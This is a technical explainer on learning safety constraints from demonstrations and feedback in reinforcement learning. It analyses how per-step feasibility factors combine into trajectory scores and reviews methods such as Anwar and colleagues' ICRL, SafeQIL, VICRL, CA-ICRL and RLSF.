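If even one demonstration breaks a rule, the search cannot find that rule. The probability formula also fails when actions have random effects, because it gives lucky outcomes a higher probability just because they are rewarding, as if the driver could choose the traffic lights. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) handles randomness with a different model of the expert. The method learns a non-negative penalty for each step and subtracts it from the reward. These penalties add up over a trajectory and need not be probabilities.

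### A learned factor for every step

Searching over single states and actions is impractical when a robot's state consists of a hundred continuous numbers. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network φ(s, a) with a sigmoid output, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. They replace 1(τ feasible) with the product of these outputs over the trajectory, so the network can learn only Markovian constraints, which a footnote in their paper defines by c(τ) = ∏ c(s_t, a_t). Here c has to mean feasibility, because a single step with zero cost would make a product of costs zero.

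The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is now

L = average over demonstrations of [β r(τ) + log φ(τ)] − log Z

where Z is the sum, or integral, of exp(β r(τ)) φ(τ) over all trajectories. Training alternates between improving φ and improving a policy that respects the current φ.

**Updating φ.** The gradient of L, which gives the direction in which to change the network's parameters, is

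∇L = (expert's average of ∇ log φ(τ)) − (policy's average of ∇ log φ(τ))

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each average splits into contributions from single steps. An update raises φ at steps the expert takes and lowers it at steps the policy takes. If both take a step equally often, the two effects cancel. If the policy crosses the bridge and the expert never does, φ falls on the bridge.

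With limited data, the network would also mark harmless steps as forbidden because the expert happened not to take them. To keep the constraints few, Anwar and colleagues add a regularizer that penalizes 1 − φ(τ) on both the expert's and the policy's trajectories. It pushes φ towards 1 unless the demonstrations support a lower value.

**Updating the policy.** The policy maximizes reward while keeping the average of 1 − φ(τ) below a budget α. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 1, so no policy can meet a budget of zero. Anwar and colleagues say they use a very small budget, but they list it as 0.0 in their settings. If that figure is exact, the penalty for violations keeps growing throughout training.

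**Reusing old trajectories.** Training a new policy after every change to φ would be slow. The method therefore updates φ several times with trajectories from the same policy, and corrects for their age by weighting each step with

ω(s, a) = φ_new(s, a) / φ_old(s, a)

The product form allows this simple weight, but the weight is an approximation. The exact weight for a step is the product of these ratios over the whole trajectory, rescaled for the change in Z. The derivation removes the other steps' ratios by treating them as independent of what happens at this step, and it assumes that Z has hardly changed. Suppose an update leaves one trajectory's factors alone and lowers each of another trajectory's 100 factors by 1%. The second trajectory should then count 0.37 times as much as the first, but the per-step weights make its steps count 0.99 times as much. Anwar and colleagues limit this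 error by ending the round of updates once the new φ implies a policy too different from the old one.

Fractional factors cause another mismatch, between the gradient formula and the paper's justification of the policy step. The formula assumes that the policy produces trajectories in proportion to exp(β r(τ)) φ(τ), so a trajectory with φ(τ) = 0.5 should appear half as often as an equally rewarding one with φ(τ) = 1. The justification instead leads to a cut-off that keeps a trajectory at full weight if 1 − φ(τ) is at most the budget α and drops it otherwise, so the trajectory with φ(τ) = 0.5 disappears when α is below 0.5. The two rules agree when every factor is 0 or 1.

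### What the experiments tested

Anwar and colleagues first tried the method on a small track where an agent earns a reward each time it drives onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. The designers want it to circle the track, but it can earn more by stepping back and forth on one tile. The other two training environments use simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, whose state has 113 dimensions. Both robots earn reward for distance, and moving backwards is easier for them, but the true constraint forbids going further back than x = −3. In the test environment, a run ends at the first violation.

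The method reached the expert's level in all three environments. So did a baseline that adds log φ to the reward and trains φ with a standard imitation method, GAIL. A classifier trained once to separate expert trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent did much worse.

The methods differed more when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraint learned with the Ant to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point-shaped robot with a different task. Only agents trained with the new method's constraint matched the expert. Both baselines avoided all violations but earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint, probably because their constraints forbade far too much.

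These results support the claim that the method can find a fixed boundary. They are weaker evidence that φ can be read as a probability, because the robots' true constraint is a wall, so the correct factor is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. Anwar and colleagues measured rewards and violations, and we can't tell from those whether steps with φ = 0.9 are safe nine times out of ten.

### Why a good fit does not make φ a probability

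There is no reason to expect such calibration from the likelihood. Suppose all trajectories have n steps, and halve φ for every state-action pair. Each φ(τ) is multiplied by 0.5^n, in the numerator and in every term of Z, so the factor cancels and the likelihood is unchanged. The demonstrations are therefore equally likely whether every permitted step is certainly safe or safe half the time.

The demonstrations can determine only the ratio between scores. Suppose two routes have equal length and reward, and the expert takes one nine times as often as the other. Their scores must then have a ratio of nine to one, but they could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.09 and 0.01. The regularizer favours the higher pair, but the designer chooses its strength, so the scale of the scores does not come from observed accidents.

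The demonstrations may not show which step is dangerous. If two steps always occur together, factors of 0.9 and 0.4 give the same likelihood as factors of 0.4 and 0.9.

All of this follows from the way φ enters the formula. Without discounting,

exp(β r(τ)) φ(τ) = exp(Σ [β r(s_t, a_t) + log φ(s_t, a_t)])

so log φ acts exactly like an extra reward. It records how much the expert avoids a step beyond what the known reward would predict, and that avoidance could come from danger, discomfort or habit. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) noted a related result, which Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) cite in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. For some classes of constraint, learning from a single task reduces to inverse reinforcement learning, the older problem of learning a reward from behaviour.

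The scale of φ(τ) matters once a designer uses it in a budget. The HalfCheetah runs have 1,000 steps, so if φ is 0.99 at every step, the product is about 0.00004, although no single step looks unsafe. For the whole run to score 0.99, each factor would have to be about 0.99999. A network that outputs values around 0.99 at every step therefore gives every long run a cost 1 − φ(τ) close to its maximum of 1, or 0.99996 in this example. Replacing one of those steps with a plainly forbidden one, at φ = 0.01, raises the cost only to 0.9999996, so the cost barely distinguishes a harmless run from a violation.

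### Two ways to turn φ into a cost

The surrogate cost −log φ avoids this saturation. In the same example, it rises from 10.05 to 14.65 when the forbidden step appears. For a single step, 1 − φ and −log φ are nearly equal when φ is close to 1, and both are about 0.01 at φ = 0.99. But 1 − φ is only 0.99 at φ = 0.01 and 1 at φ = 0, whereas −log φ is 4.6 at φ = 0.01 and infinite at φ = 0.

Adding 1 − φ over the steps instead of −log φ can change which trajectory looks safer. Suppose one trajectory contains a step with φ = 0.01 and another contains three steps with φ = 0.6, while all their other factors are 1. Adding 1 − φ gives 0.99 and 1.2, so the first trajectory looks safer. Adding −log φ gives 4.6 and 1.5, so the second looks safer. The products of the factors are 0.01 and 0.216, which also rank the second as safer.

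Applying 1 − φ to the whole trajectory removes that disagreement, because 1 − φ(τ) and −log φ(τ) always rank single trajectories alike. They can still rank policies differently. If every run of one policy scores φ = 0.5, its average cost is 0.5 under 1 − φ and 0.69 under −log φ. If another policy scores 1 on 80% of its runs and 0.01 on the rest, its average costs are 0.20 and 0.92. The second policy is more likely to produce a safe run, but its average logarithmic cost is higher.

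The choice does not change which policies are permitted when all factors are 0 or 1 and the budget is zero. Anwar and colleagues note that any positive cost for forbidden pairs works in that case. The two per-step sums also rank policies the same way if φ takes only two values, 1 and some smaller number, because both sums then count the same steps and differ only in the amount each step adds.

With a fixed penalty weight, a large enough reward can outweigh the bounded cost of a step that is almost certainly unsafe. The logarithmic cost of such a step can be arbitrarily large, but it is also very sensitive to small errors near zero. If a network outputs 0.0001 where it should output 0.01, the logarithmic cost doubles, while the bounded cost rises by less than 0.01.

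### Failure, or the point of no return

Even a perfect yes/no classifier may learn a different set from the one the expert had in mind. For example, suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres away. If it can slow down by at most 8 metres per second each second, it needs at least 25 metres to stop. It has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid the wall by braking. An expert who never hits walls never gets into this state either.

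Qadri and colleagues distinguish the failure set, here the states in which the car touches the wall, from the backward reachable tube. The tube contains the failure set and the states from which no policy can guarantee that the car will avoid that set. The researchers prove that, with a known reward, an expert who avoids the failure set has the same best policies as an expert who avoids the tube. This is because any policy that enters the tube ends in failure, and any policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set. We therefore cannot tell from demonstrations of the best behaviour which of the two the expert is avoiding.

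A second proof shows that idealized constraint learning recovers the tube. It starts with a policy that obeys no constraint and is random enough to visit every state. The best classifier between that policy's states and the expert's depends on how often the policy visits each state divided by how often the expert does. This ratio is infinite where the expert never goes and finite everywhere else, so if the expert visits every state outside the tube, the states with an infinite ratio are exactly those in the tube.

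That condition on the expert is demanding. Qadri and colleagues relax it by combining demonstrations of many tasks, which together cover more of the safe region. They also treat failure from inside the tube as certain, which holds when there are no disturbances or the disturbances are always at their worst. Under milder wind, an expert might pass through part of the tube unharmed.

Scobee and Sastry had built a simple version of the same idea into their search. Whenever their constraints leave a state with no permitted action, they also forbid any action certain to lead there, and they repeat this until nothing changes.

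Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated cars driving around a round obstacle. Both had a basic speed of 0.6, and disturbances could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could change its speed by 1.5, enough to reverse faster than the strongest push. The less agile car could change its speed by only 0.7, barely enough to stop. From about 200 demonstrations for each car, a multi-task learning method produced sets that resembled the tubes computed directly from the cars' dynamics. The learned set was close to the obstacle for the agile car and visibly larger for the other. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to regions that the demonstrations hardly covered. They add that earlier experiments mostly used agile systems, for which the two sets nearly coincide.

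The two sets give different products only if the trajectory ends before the crash. If a recording of the braking car continues until the crash, both give φ(τ) = 0. If it stops a second earlier, a factor that marks only contact with the wall gives φ(τ) = 1, while a factor that marks the tube gives 0. The tube version is more useful as a warning, but it depends on the car as well as the wall. A car with better brakes could stop in time from the same state, so the correct φ(s, a) differs between the two cars.

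The learned constraint can therefore be too cautious when transferred from a sluggish system to an agile one. Transfer from a very agile system is less of a problem, because its learned set is close to the true failure set and the new system can determine its own braking distance. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint for each of several systems and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids, which should come close to the failure set. They argued for these consequences mathematically but did not test them with new policies.

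### Using Q-values to reward recovery

Papadopoulos and Vouros object to scoring the trajectory as a whole. They find the product too strict and argue that it punishes an entire trajectory for one doubtful step, so the agent has little reason to learn how to return to safety. They also worry about the opposite error, that a trajectory with some unsafe steps may look promising if φ is around 0.5 and the reward is high.

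Their algorithm, SafeQIL, works with Q-values. A Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. SafeQIL trains a classifier φ(s) to estimate whether a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent then receives a mixture of the task reward and a safety penalty,

R = φ(s) × task reward + (1 − φ(s)) × log φ(s)

The task reward dominates in states that resemble the demonstrations, while the penalty dominates in unfamiliar states. An agent that strays can still improve its total by returning to familiar states, where it earns task rewards again.

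SafeQIL adds a safeguard against unfamiliar states that only appear to offer high reward. For each one, it finds a similar demonstrated state and penalizes any Q-value above the estimate for that demonstrated state. The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, the least similar one, but it is clear from the text that the nearest state is intended. Another term fits the Q-values directly to the demonstrated steps.

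The method still partly uses a product, because a sum of log φ is the logarithm of a product. But the weight 1 − φ greatly reduces the penalty for steps where φ is close to 1. Without discounting, 1,000 steps with φ = 0.99 would add up to a penalty of about 10 under plain −log φ but only 0.1 under the weighted version. A single step with φ = 0.01 still adds about 4.6. Even plain −log φ would give an agent some reason to recover, since every later step adds its own penalty. Under the all-steps rule, a recovery cannot make the run safe, but SafeQIL addresses the more practical question of what the agent should do next.

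Also, the classifier's output measures resemblance to the demonstrations, which has no direct link to safety. The classifier is trained to distinguish demonstrated states from states the agent has visited. If the two collections matched perfectly, the ideal output would be 0.5 everywhere, even if every state were safe.

Papadopoulos and Vouros compared the algorithms on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot environments. Each algorithm learned from 40 trajectories that a human had recorded with a keyboard without any violation. The comparison included Anwar and colleagues' method, VICRL (the method of Liu and colleagues, which treats the constraint itself as uncertain) and SAC-GAIL, a pure imitation method. SAC is a standard learning algorithm without constraints, on which SafeQIL builds. The table gives average reward and average safety cost over three training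 runs:

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | SAC | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Point robot, circle | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car, press buttons | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Car, push a box | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

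SafeQIL had a lower average cost than both unconstrained SAC and Anwar and colleagues' method on every task. The paper's conclusion also claims a consistent reduction compared with VICRL, but VICRL had the lower average cost on three of the four tasks. On the two car tasks, VICRL's lower cost came with much worse rewards, but SafeQIL's rewards were negative too, so it hardly solved those tasks either. The averages are also uncertain. On the button task, SafeQIL's average cost of 70 has a standard deviation of 73.

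Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on the goal task with parts of it removed. Removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the average cost from 34 to 45. Removing the cap on Q-values instead lowered the average cost from 34 to 29 but made it vary far more between training runs. The cap therefore seems to improve consistency at least as much as safety.

More demonstrations generally made the algorithms worse. Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with two, four and eight times as many trajectories, and SafeQIL's balance of reward and cost got worse as the data grew. They suspect that the human's habits changed between recording sessions, so the data contained conflicting actions for similar states. They say the method is also limited by poor coverage, a classifier that is badly calibrated in unfamiliar regions, and a crude search for the nearest demonstrated state.

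## A score that stands for the share of people who would call a trajectory safe

Demonstrations do not determine the scale of φ, so a learned score of 0.9 has no agreed meaning. In their lane-change example, Subramanian and colleagues define φ(τ) as the fraction of people who would judge the trajectory safe, and φ(s, a) as the fraction who would judge a single step safe. A score of 0.9 then means that nine in ten people would judge it safe, which a survey could check. This definition suits questions on which sensible drivers disagree, such as how much room to leave when merging.

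The product of the step fractions need not equal φ(τ). Take ten steps and suppose that 90% of people approve of each one. The share who approve of all ten depends on who objects:

| Who objects | Approve each step | Approve all ten |
|---|---|---|
| People object independently at each step | 90% | 35% |
| The same tenth of people objects every time | 90% | 90% |
| A different tenth objects at each step | 90% | 0% |

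The step fractions are identical in all three rows, so no formula that uses only those fractions can tell the rows apart.

Here the step label ψ_t is 1 if a randomly chosen person approves of step t. These labels are unlikely to be independent, because people apply similar standards from one step to the next. If some people are stricter than others about everything, the product is lower than the share who would approve of the whole trajectory. It can also be too high. Suppose half of the judges object only to hard braking and the other half only to tight merges. A trajectory with one of each has two factors of 0.5 and a product of 0.25, but nobody approves of it.

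A researcher who wants φ(τ) should show people the whole manoeuvre, or at least ask each person about every step and keep each person's answers together. Showing each step to a different group and recording the percentages loses the information about whether the same people object to different steps.

### Judges who accept every step but reject the whole

The table assumes that people approve of a trajectory exactly when they approve of all its steps. Suppose a car changes lanes five times in a minute, each time with plenty of room and proper signalling. Everyone might accept every step, but 70% might still call the driving erratic. Every factor is then 1, so the product is 1, but φ(τ) is 0.3. The usual bounds on the product don't help, because they depend on the same assumption.

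Survey results can reveal such judges. In the example of the driver who merges twice, 95% of observers accept one wide gap and one tight gap, in either order, but only 60% accept two tight gaps. If every observer judged each merge separately, at most 5% would object to a tight first merge and at most 5% to a tight second merge, so at least 90% would accept both. Only 60% do, so at least 30% of observers must accept each tight merge on its own but reject the pair.

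An extra factor can account for these people:

φ(τ) = P(approves every step) × P(accepts the whole | approves every step)

This product is exact as long as nobody who rejects a step accepts the whole trajectory. For the car that keeps changing lanes, it is 1 × 0.3, because everyone accepts each step and 30% of them accept the whole trajectory. The second factor depends on the entire trajectory, so it can't be computed from one state and one action.

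### A product for each type of judge

When people do judge step by step but have different standards, we can group them into types, use a product within each type, and average the results:

φ(τ) = Σ_k w_k ∏ φ_k(s_t, a_t)

Here w_k is the share of people who belong to type k, and φ_k(s, a) is the fraction of that type who approve of the step.

Suppose 80% of judges are relaxed and approve of any given step with probability 0.99, while the other 20% are cautious and approve with probability 0.54. Overall, 90% approve of each step. For ten steps, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.99^10 + 0.2 × 0.54^10 = 0.724. Multiplying the overall fractions gives 0.349, less than half the correct share, because the chain rule requires each factor to be conditioned on approval of the earlier steps. A judge who approved of the first step is more likely to be relaxed, so the correct factor for the second step is 0.936,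 and later factors rise towards 0.99.

We can also treat each person as a separate type. If every person's verdict on each step is fixed, all the factors φ_k are 0 or 1, and the product within each type needs no independence assumption. The formula then counts the people who approve of every step, and it can reproduce every row of the table. With only a few types, the formula still requires disagreement within a type to be independent from step to step. No number of types can represent the observers who reject two tight merges but accept either one alone.

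Learning constraints from demonstrations raises a similar problem when the demonstrators differ. Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, note that a single constraint function fits poorly when experts respect different constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes instead that all the experts obey the same hard constraints but have different goals. Its algorithm repeatedly groups the trajectories, learning separate reward weights for each group and one set of constraints for all of them.

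The meaning of φ depends on which assumption we make about drivers. A driver who never overtakes lowers the estimated share of people who call overtaking safe if we assume that drivers respect different constraints, but not if we assume that they differ only in what they want.

### When the learner is unsure of φ

The same average appears when a learner does not know the correct factor. Suppose every step is safe with the same unknown probability p, and the steps are independent given p. A learner that starts with all values of p equally likely and then observes 98 steps, all safe, ends up with a Beta(99, 1) distribution for p. Beta distributions describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Here, the two parameters are each one more than the number of safe and unsafe steps observed, 98 and 0.

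The mean of p is 0.99, and multiplying that mean over the next 100 steps gives 0.366. The density of p is 99p^98, however, so the expected safety of those steps is

E[p^100] = ∫ 99 p^98 × p^100 dp = 99/199 = 0.497

The chain rule gives the same answer. Each safe step raises the learner's estimate for the next one, so the factors are 99/100, 100/101 and so on up to 198/199, which cancel to 99/199. The relative gap widens with length: for 1,000 steps, the expected safety is 0.090, while 0.99^1000 is about 0.00004.

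Even 0.497 suggests more certainty than the learner has. The learner knows the safety of one step to within a percentage point or two, but the safety of a hundred steps, p^100, is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. There is about a 10% chance that it is below 0.1 and about a 10% chance that it is above 0.9.

VICRL, the method of Liu and colleagues, instead represents this uncertainty by giving each state-action pair its own Beta distribution, whose two parameters come from a neural network. During training, the method draws a factor φ from each pair's distribution and uses 1 − φ as the policy's cost for that pair. A further term penalizes distributions that differ from a prior Beta distribution. Strictly, this term should compare two distributions over the whole function φ, but Liu and colleagues replace it with a sum of comparisons, one for each pair, because that is easier to compute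 in small batches.

The network tends to give similar distributions to similar states, but it does not link the draws. Suppose a trajectory visits 100 different pairs and each factor is a separate draw from Beta(99, 1). The expected product is 0.366, with a standard deviation of 0.037, because high draws offset low ones. If all 100 factors instead share a single draw, the expected product is 0.497 and the standard deviation is 0.289. Separate draws are appropriate when the hazard at each pair is unknown and unrelated to the others. If the uncertainty is about how strict people are in general, separate draws greatly understate the uncertainty in the trajectory's score.

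### How the separate distributions performed

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to compare methods of learning constraints. It has five simulated robots, each with a limit on its position, and a motorway simulation based on recordings of German traffic. They train an expert with access to the true constraint and give the learning algorithms only its runs without violations. The table shows the percentage of test runs in which the resulting policies broke the true constraint. GACL is the GAIL baseline that adds log φ to the reward, and BC2L trains a classifier to separate the expert's behaviour from the policy's.

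| Task | VICRL | Anwar and colleagues | GACL | BC2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 40 | 0 | 47 |
| Ant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 39 | 73 | 100 | 58 |
| Walker | 7 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Swimmer | 59 | 88 | 42 | 84 |
| Motorway, speed limit | 24 | 31 | 14 | 33 |
| Motorway, minimum gap | 31 | 41 | 19 | 33 |

VICRL had fewer violations than Anwar and colleagues' method on six of the seven tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its use of sampled constraints, which makes the policy more cautious. GACL had the fewest violations on the motorway, but it drove badly, with average rewards of −19.1 and −17.0, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for VICRL.

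Liu and colleagues also compared the methods in small grid worlds, where they could draw the learned constraints on a map. Most methods forbade more than the true constraint did. They also tested demonstrators who sometimes broke the constraint, as would happen if some drivers did not accept a rule that others followed. All the methods produced more violations as the share of such demonstrations grew. Anwar and colleagues' method performed best, but it also did much worse when 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation.

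The true constraints in the benchmark do not come from a survey of drivers. The minimum gap on the motorway is 20 metres, whereas the two-second rule would require 60 at the typical speed of 30 metres per second. Liu and colleagues tried gaps of 40 and 60 metres, but even agents given the constraint performed poorly, often leaving the road to keep the gap. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can recover a fixed threshold, and provides little evidence of how well φ matches human opinion.

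### One distribution for the whole trajectory

In confidence-aware inverse constrained reinforcement learning (CA-ICRL), Subramanian and colleagues put a single Beta distribution on φ(τ), which avoids both the product of per-step factors and the separate draws.

A neural network compares the trajectory with each expert trajectory, using the same weights every time. Each comparison produces two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as fractional counts of evidence that the trajectory is feasible or infeasible. These counts determine the two parameters of the Beta distribution. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes that both parameters grow as demonstrations are added. Because the network receives the whole trajectory, it can in principle give a low score to a sequence of steps that are each acceptable on their own.

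The user chooses a confidence level λ, such as 90%. The score φ*(τ) is the 1 − λ quantile of the Beta distribution, which is the value that the true share φ(τ) exceeds with probability λ. If λ = 0.9 and n comparisons each add a full count for "feasible" and none for "infeasible", the distribution is Beta(n + 1, 1) and the score is 0.1^(1/(n+1)). The score is then 0.81 for n = 10, 0.98 for n = 100 and 0.992 for n = 300. Earlier methods used the mean of the distribution, which is already 0.92 for n = 10.

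More demonstrations reduce the learner's uncertainty about the share, but not the disagreement among people. If 60% of people would approve of a manoeuvre, more demonstrations should bring φ* closer to 0.6, not to 1.

Training alternates as usual between improving the constraint and improving the policy, with φ* replacing φ in the likelihood of the demonstrations. The quantile has no simple formula, so the program looks it up in a table and estimates its gradient by finite differences. When the program reuses trajectories from an older policy, it weights each one by φ*_new(τ) / φ*_old(τ). This ratio is computed over the whole trajectory, so it avoids the per-step approximation in Anwar and colleagues' method, but it still leaves out the change in the normalizer Z.

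The paper's condition on the policy appears to contain a mistake. It reads

E[φ*(τ)] ≤ ε

where ε is slightly above 0. With ε = 0.01, the policy would have to choose trajectories that hardly anyone considers safe. Subramanian and colleagues print the same condition in the conference version. They almost certainly mean

E[1 − φ*(τ)] ≤ ε

which requires an average score of at least 0.99. Their own background section sets the cost of a step to 1 − φ(s, a), and both Anwar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues limit 1 − φ(τ) for whole trajectories. The corrected condition also explains why a higher confidence level makes the policy more cautious. Raising λ lowers φ*, which makes the corrected condition harder to meet but the printed one easier.

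### Testing whether there are enough demonstrations

With few demonstrations, φ* is low for most trajectories, so the policy has little freedom and earns little reward. CA-ICRL therefore uses the policy's reward to show when more data is needed. The user sets a confidence level and a minimum reward δ. CA-ICRL learns a constraint at that confidence level, trains a policy under it, and checks whether the policy earns at least δ. If it doesn't, the user collects more demonstrations and repeats the process, or accepts a lower confidence level.

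A test can fail for reasons other than too few demonstrations. The policy may have trained badly, or the true constraint may make δ impossible to achieve, in which case more demonstrations will not help.

### What the confidence level guarantees

Subramanian and colleagues aim for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ. They support this with experiments but do not prove it, and there are reasons for caution.

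The likelihood depends on the network's output only through φ*. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore offset a higher λ by changing its counts to keep φ* the same. The main obstacle is the limit on the counts. If the program adds the counts up, ten demonstrations cannot produce a score above 0.81 at λ = 0.9, whatever the network learns.

The confidence level also applies to each trajectory separately. Being 90% sure of each score is weaker than being 90% sure of all of them together, and how much weaker depends on whether the errors coincide, as with the judges' objections.

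Finally, the method assumes that the experts never make mistakes, and the demonstrations contain no record of anyone disapproving. The "infeasible" counts come from the network's comparisons, so the data contains no direct evidence of what share of people would object.

### Experiments with CA-ICRL

Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on the same seven tasks as Liu and colleagues, with random noise added to the robots' movements, and repeated each experiment 50 times. At a confidence level of 70%, the violation rate during training fell below 30% for every robot except the pendulum, on which all the methods failed. CA-ICRL generally had fewer violations and higher rewards than the four methods in the table above, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

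On the Walker task, they used 150 demonstrations and confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Raising the confidence level reduced both violations and reward. They found levels of 70% to 80% the best compromise. With the level fixed at 80%, they tried 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations. The violation rate ended below 20% each time, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. Reaching a higher minimum reward, from 1,000 up to 2,000, also took more demonstrations. Using more than 300 demonstrations, even 20,000, brought little further benefit.

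Subramanian and colleagues take a violation rate below 1 − λ as evidence that the learned constraint has confidence λ. But the violation rate describes the policy's runs, while the confidence level concerns the constraint itself. Suppose every training run produces a constraint that is slightly too loose, and the resulting policies break the true constraint 20% of the time. They would pass the test at λ = 0.7, although the learned constraint is never as strict as the true one. The violation rate can also exceed 1 − λ when the learned constraint is good, because the policy may fail to obey it.

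Subramanian and colleagues also tested calibration, meaning whether trajectories with a score of, say, 0.8 are feasible 80% of the time. They scored 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories for each robot. CA-ICRL was better calibrated than VICRL on four robots and about equal on the pendulum. They determined feasibility from the simulator's position limit, so a good result shows that the score predicts violations of that limit in an evenly balanced sample. Testing whether the score matches the share of people who would call a trajectory safe would require asking people to judge the trajectories.

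The comparison with every expert trajectory makes CA-ICRL slower than earlier methods. On a machine with two high-end graphics processors, the robot experiments took about 80 hours on average and the motorway experiments about 95. Subramanian and colleagues say the method does not scale well to very large sets of demonstrations.

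## One safe-or-unsafe label for many steps: recovering the factors

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) ask an evaluator for disapproval directly instead of inferring it from what experts avoid. Their algorithm, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), runs the current policy, shows the evaluator some of the resulting trajectories, and uses the verdicts to infer which state-action pairs are unsafe. It then improves the policy and repeats. The designer supplies the reward and a limit on the total cost. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and each safe step has a cost of 0.

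The evaluator, a person or a program, watches the whole trajectory and then labels each consecutive segment of k steps as safe or unsafe. Every step gets its own label when k = 1, but a thousand steps may share one label when k is the length of the trajectory. A single label is far less work for the evaluator, but an unsafe label doesn't identify which step was at fault.

The evaluator must call a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expect people to be less consistent when they count violations or go by a general impression. The rule also makes the product correct, because it excludes judges who accept every step of a drive but reject the whole drive. Each step is either safe or unsafe, so the true factors are all 0 or 1, and multiplying them requires no independence assumption.

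### Any one cause is enough

During training the estimated factors lie between 0 and 1, and the product becomes a noisy-OR model. In such a model, several possible causes act independently, and any one of them is enough to produce the effect. For example, several infections could each explain a fever. If infection i causes a fever with probability q_i, then

P(fever) = 1 − ∏ (1 − q_i)

In RLSF the effect is an "unsafe" label, the possible causes are the steps, and q = 1 − φ(s, a).

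The causes in a noisy-OR model are independent, but a learner's uncertainty about them may be correlated, for instance when a segment repeats the same state-action pair. Multiplying the learner's per-step estimates then understates the probability that the segment is safe, until no uncertainty about that pair remains.

Inferring the safety of each step from one label for the whole trajectory is a case of multiple-instance learning. In its standard form, which Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) describe in *SafeMIL*, a bag of items is positive if at least one item is positive, and the learner knows only the bag's label.

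### Why long products stall the training

The obvious way to fit the factors is to choose the ones that make the evaluator's labels most probable. If P is the product of the factors φ over a segment, a safe segment adds −log P to the training loss and an unsafe segment adds −log(1 − P). The first term is a sum of −log φ over the steps, but the second can't be split into a sum of per-step terms.

Suppose an untrained network outputs 0.5 for every step of a 1,000-step run. Then P is 2^−1000, or about 10^−301, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Even with perfect arithmetic, the unsafe runs would teach the network almost nothing. The loss of an unsafe run changes with the factor φ_t at the rate

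P / (φ_t (1 − P))

which is about 2^−999 here. For a safe run the rate has size 1/φ_t, which is 2. The unsafe runs have no influence because the model already predicts, with near certainty, that every run is unsafe. Meanwhile, the safe runs push all the factors up. Once P is close to 1, dividing by 1 − P can make the rate enormous, and if rounding turns P into exactly 1, the loss of an unsafe run is infinite. Chirra and colleagues tried a few training steps with this loss on whole trajectories and found large gradients that soon vanished or exploded.

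The problem's severity depends on where training starts. If every factor started at 0.999, P would be 0.37, and the two rates would be 0.58 and 1.00, which are usable. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, later fitted the exact likelihood on runs of up to 1,000 steps. Their network outputs the logarithm of each factor, keeps it above −7 and adds the logarithms. This prevents the rounding error, though it would not restore the gradient of a run whose P is tiny. In these long tasks, they also collect a label for the run so far after every 20 steps, so some of their products have few factors.

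### Blaming every step

RLSF avoids the problem by changing the loss for unsafe segments. It replaces 1 − ∏ φ, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with ∏ (1 − φ), the probability that every step is unsafe. The new probability is never larger than the original, because if every step is unsafe, at least one is. Its negative logarithm is therefore never smaller, so the new loss is an upper bound on the exact one. The two losses are equal when a segment has only one step.

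For longer segments the bound can be very loose. Suppose a network correctly assigns a factor of 0.01 to the one unsafe step in a run of 1,000 and 0.99 to each of the others. The exact loss is practically zero, but the new loss is about 4,600 because it penalizes the high factors on the 999 safe steps. If the new loss is low, the exact loss must be low too, but the factors that minimize the two can be quite different.

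The advantage is that the new loss is a sum over steps. RLSF copies each segment's label onto all of its steps, mixes the steps together and trains an ordinary classifier on them. For one state-action pair, let d_g be how often it occurs in safe segments and d_b how often it occurs in unsafe ones. The pair's share of the loss is

−d_g log φ − d_b log(1 − φ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives d_g / φ = d_b / (1 − φ), and hence

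φ*(s, a) = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

RLSF treats a pair as forbidden if φ* is below 1/2.

Suppose a car's early policy merges too tightly on most runs, and a tight merge occurs in every unsafe run but never in a safe one. Cruising in the right-hand lane is harmless, but it occurs 30 times in safe runs and 70 times in unsafe ones, so φ* = 0.3 and RLSF forbids it. RLSF correctly gives the tight merge a factor of 0. Maximizing the exact likelihood would have given the correct factors for both, because 1 for cruising and 0 for the tight merge fit every label perfectly.

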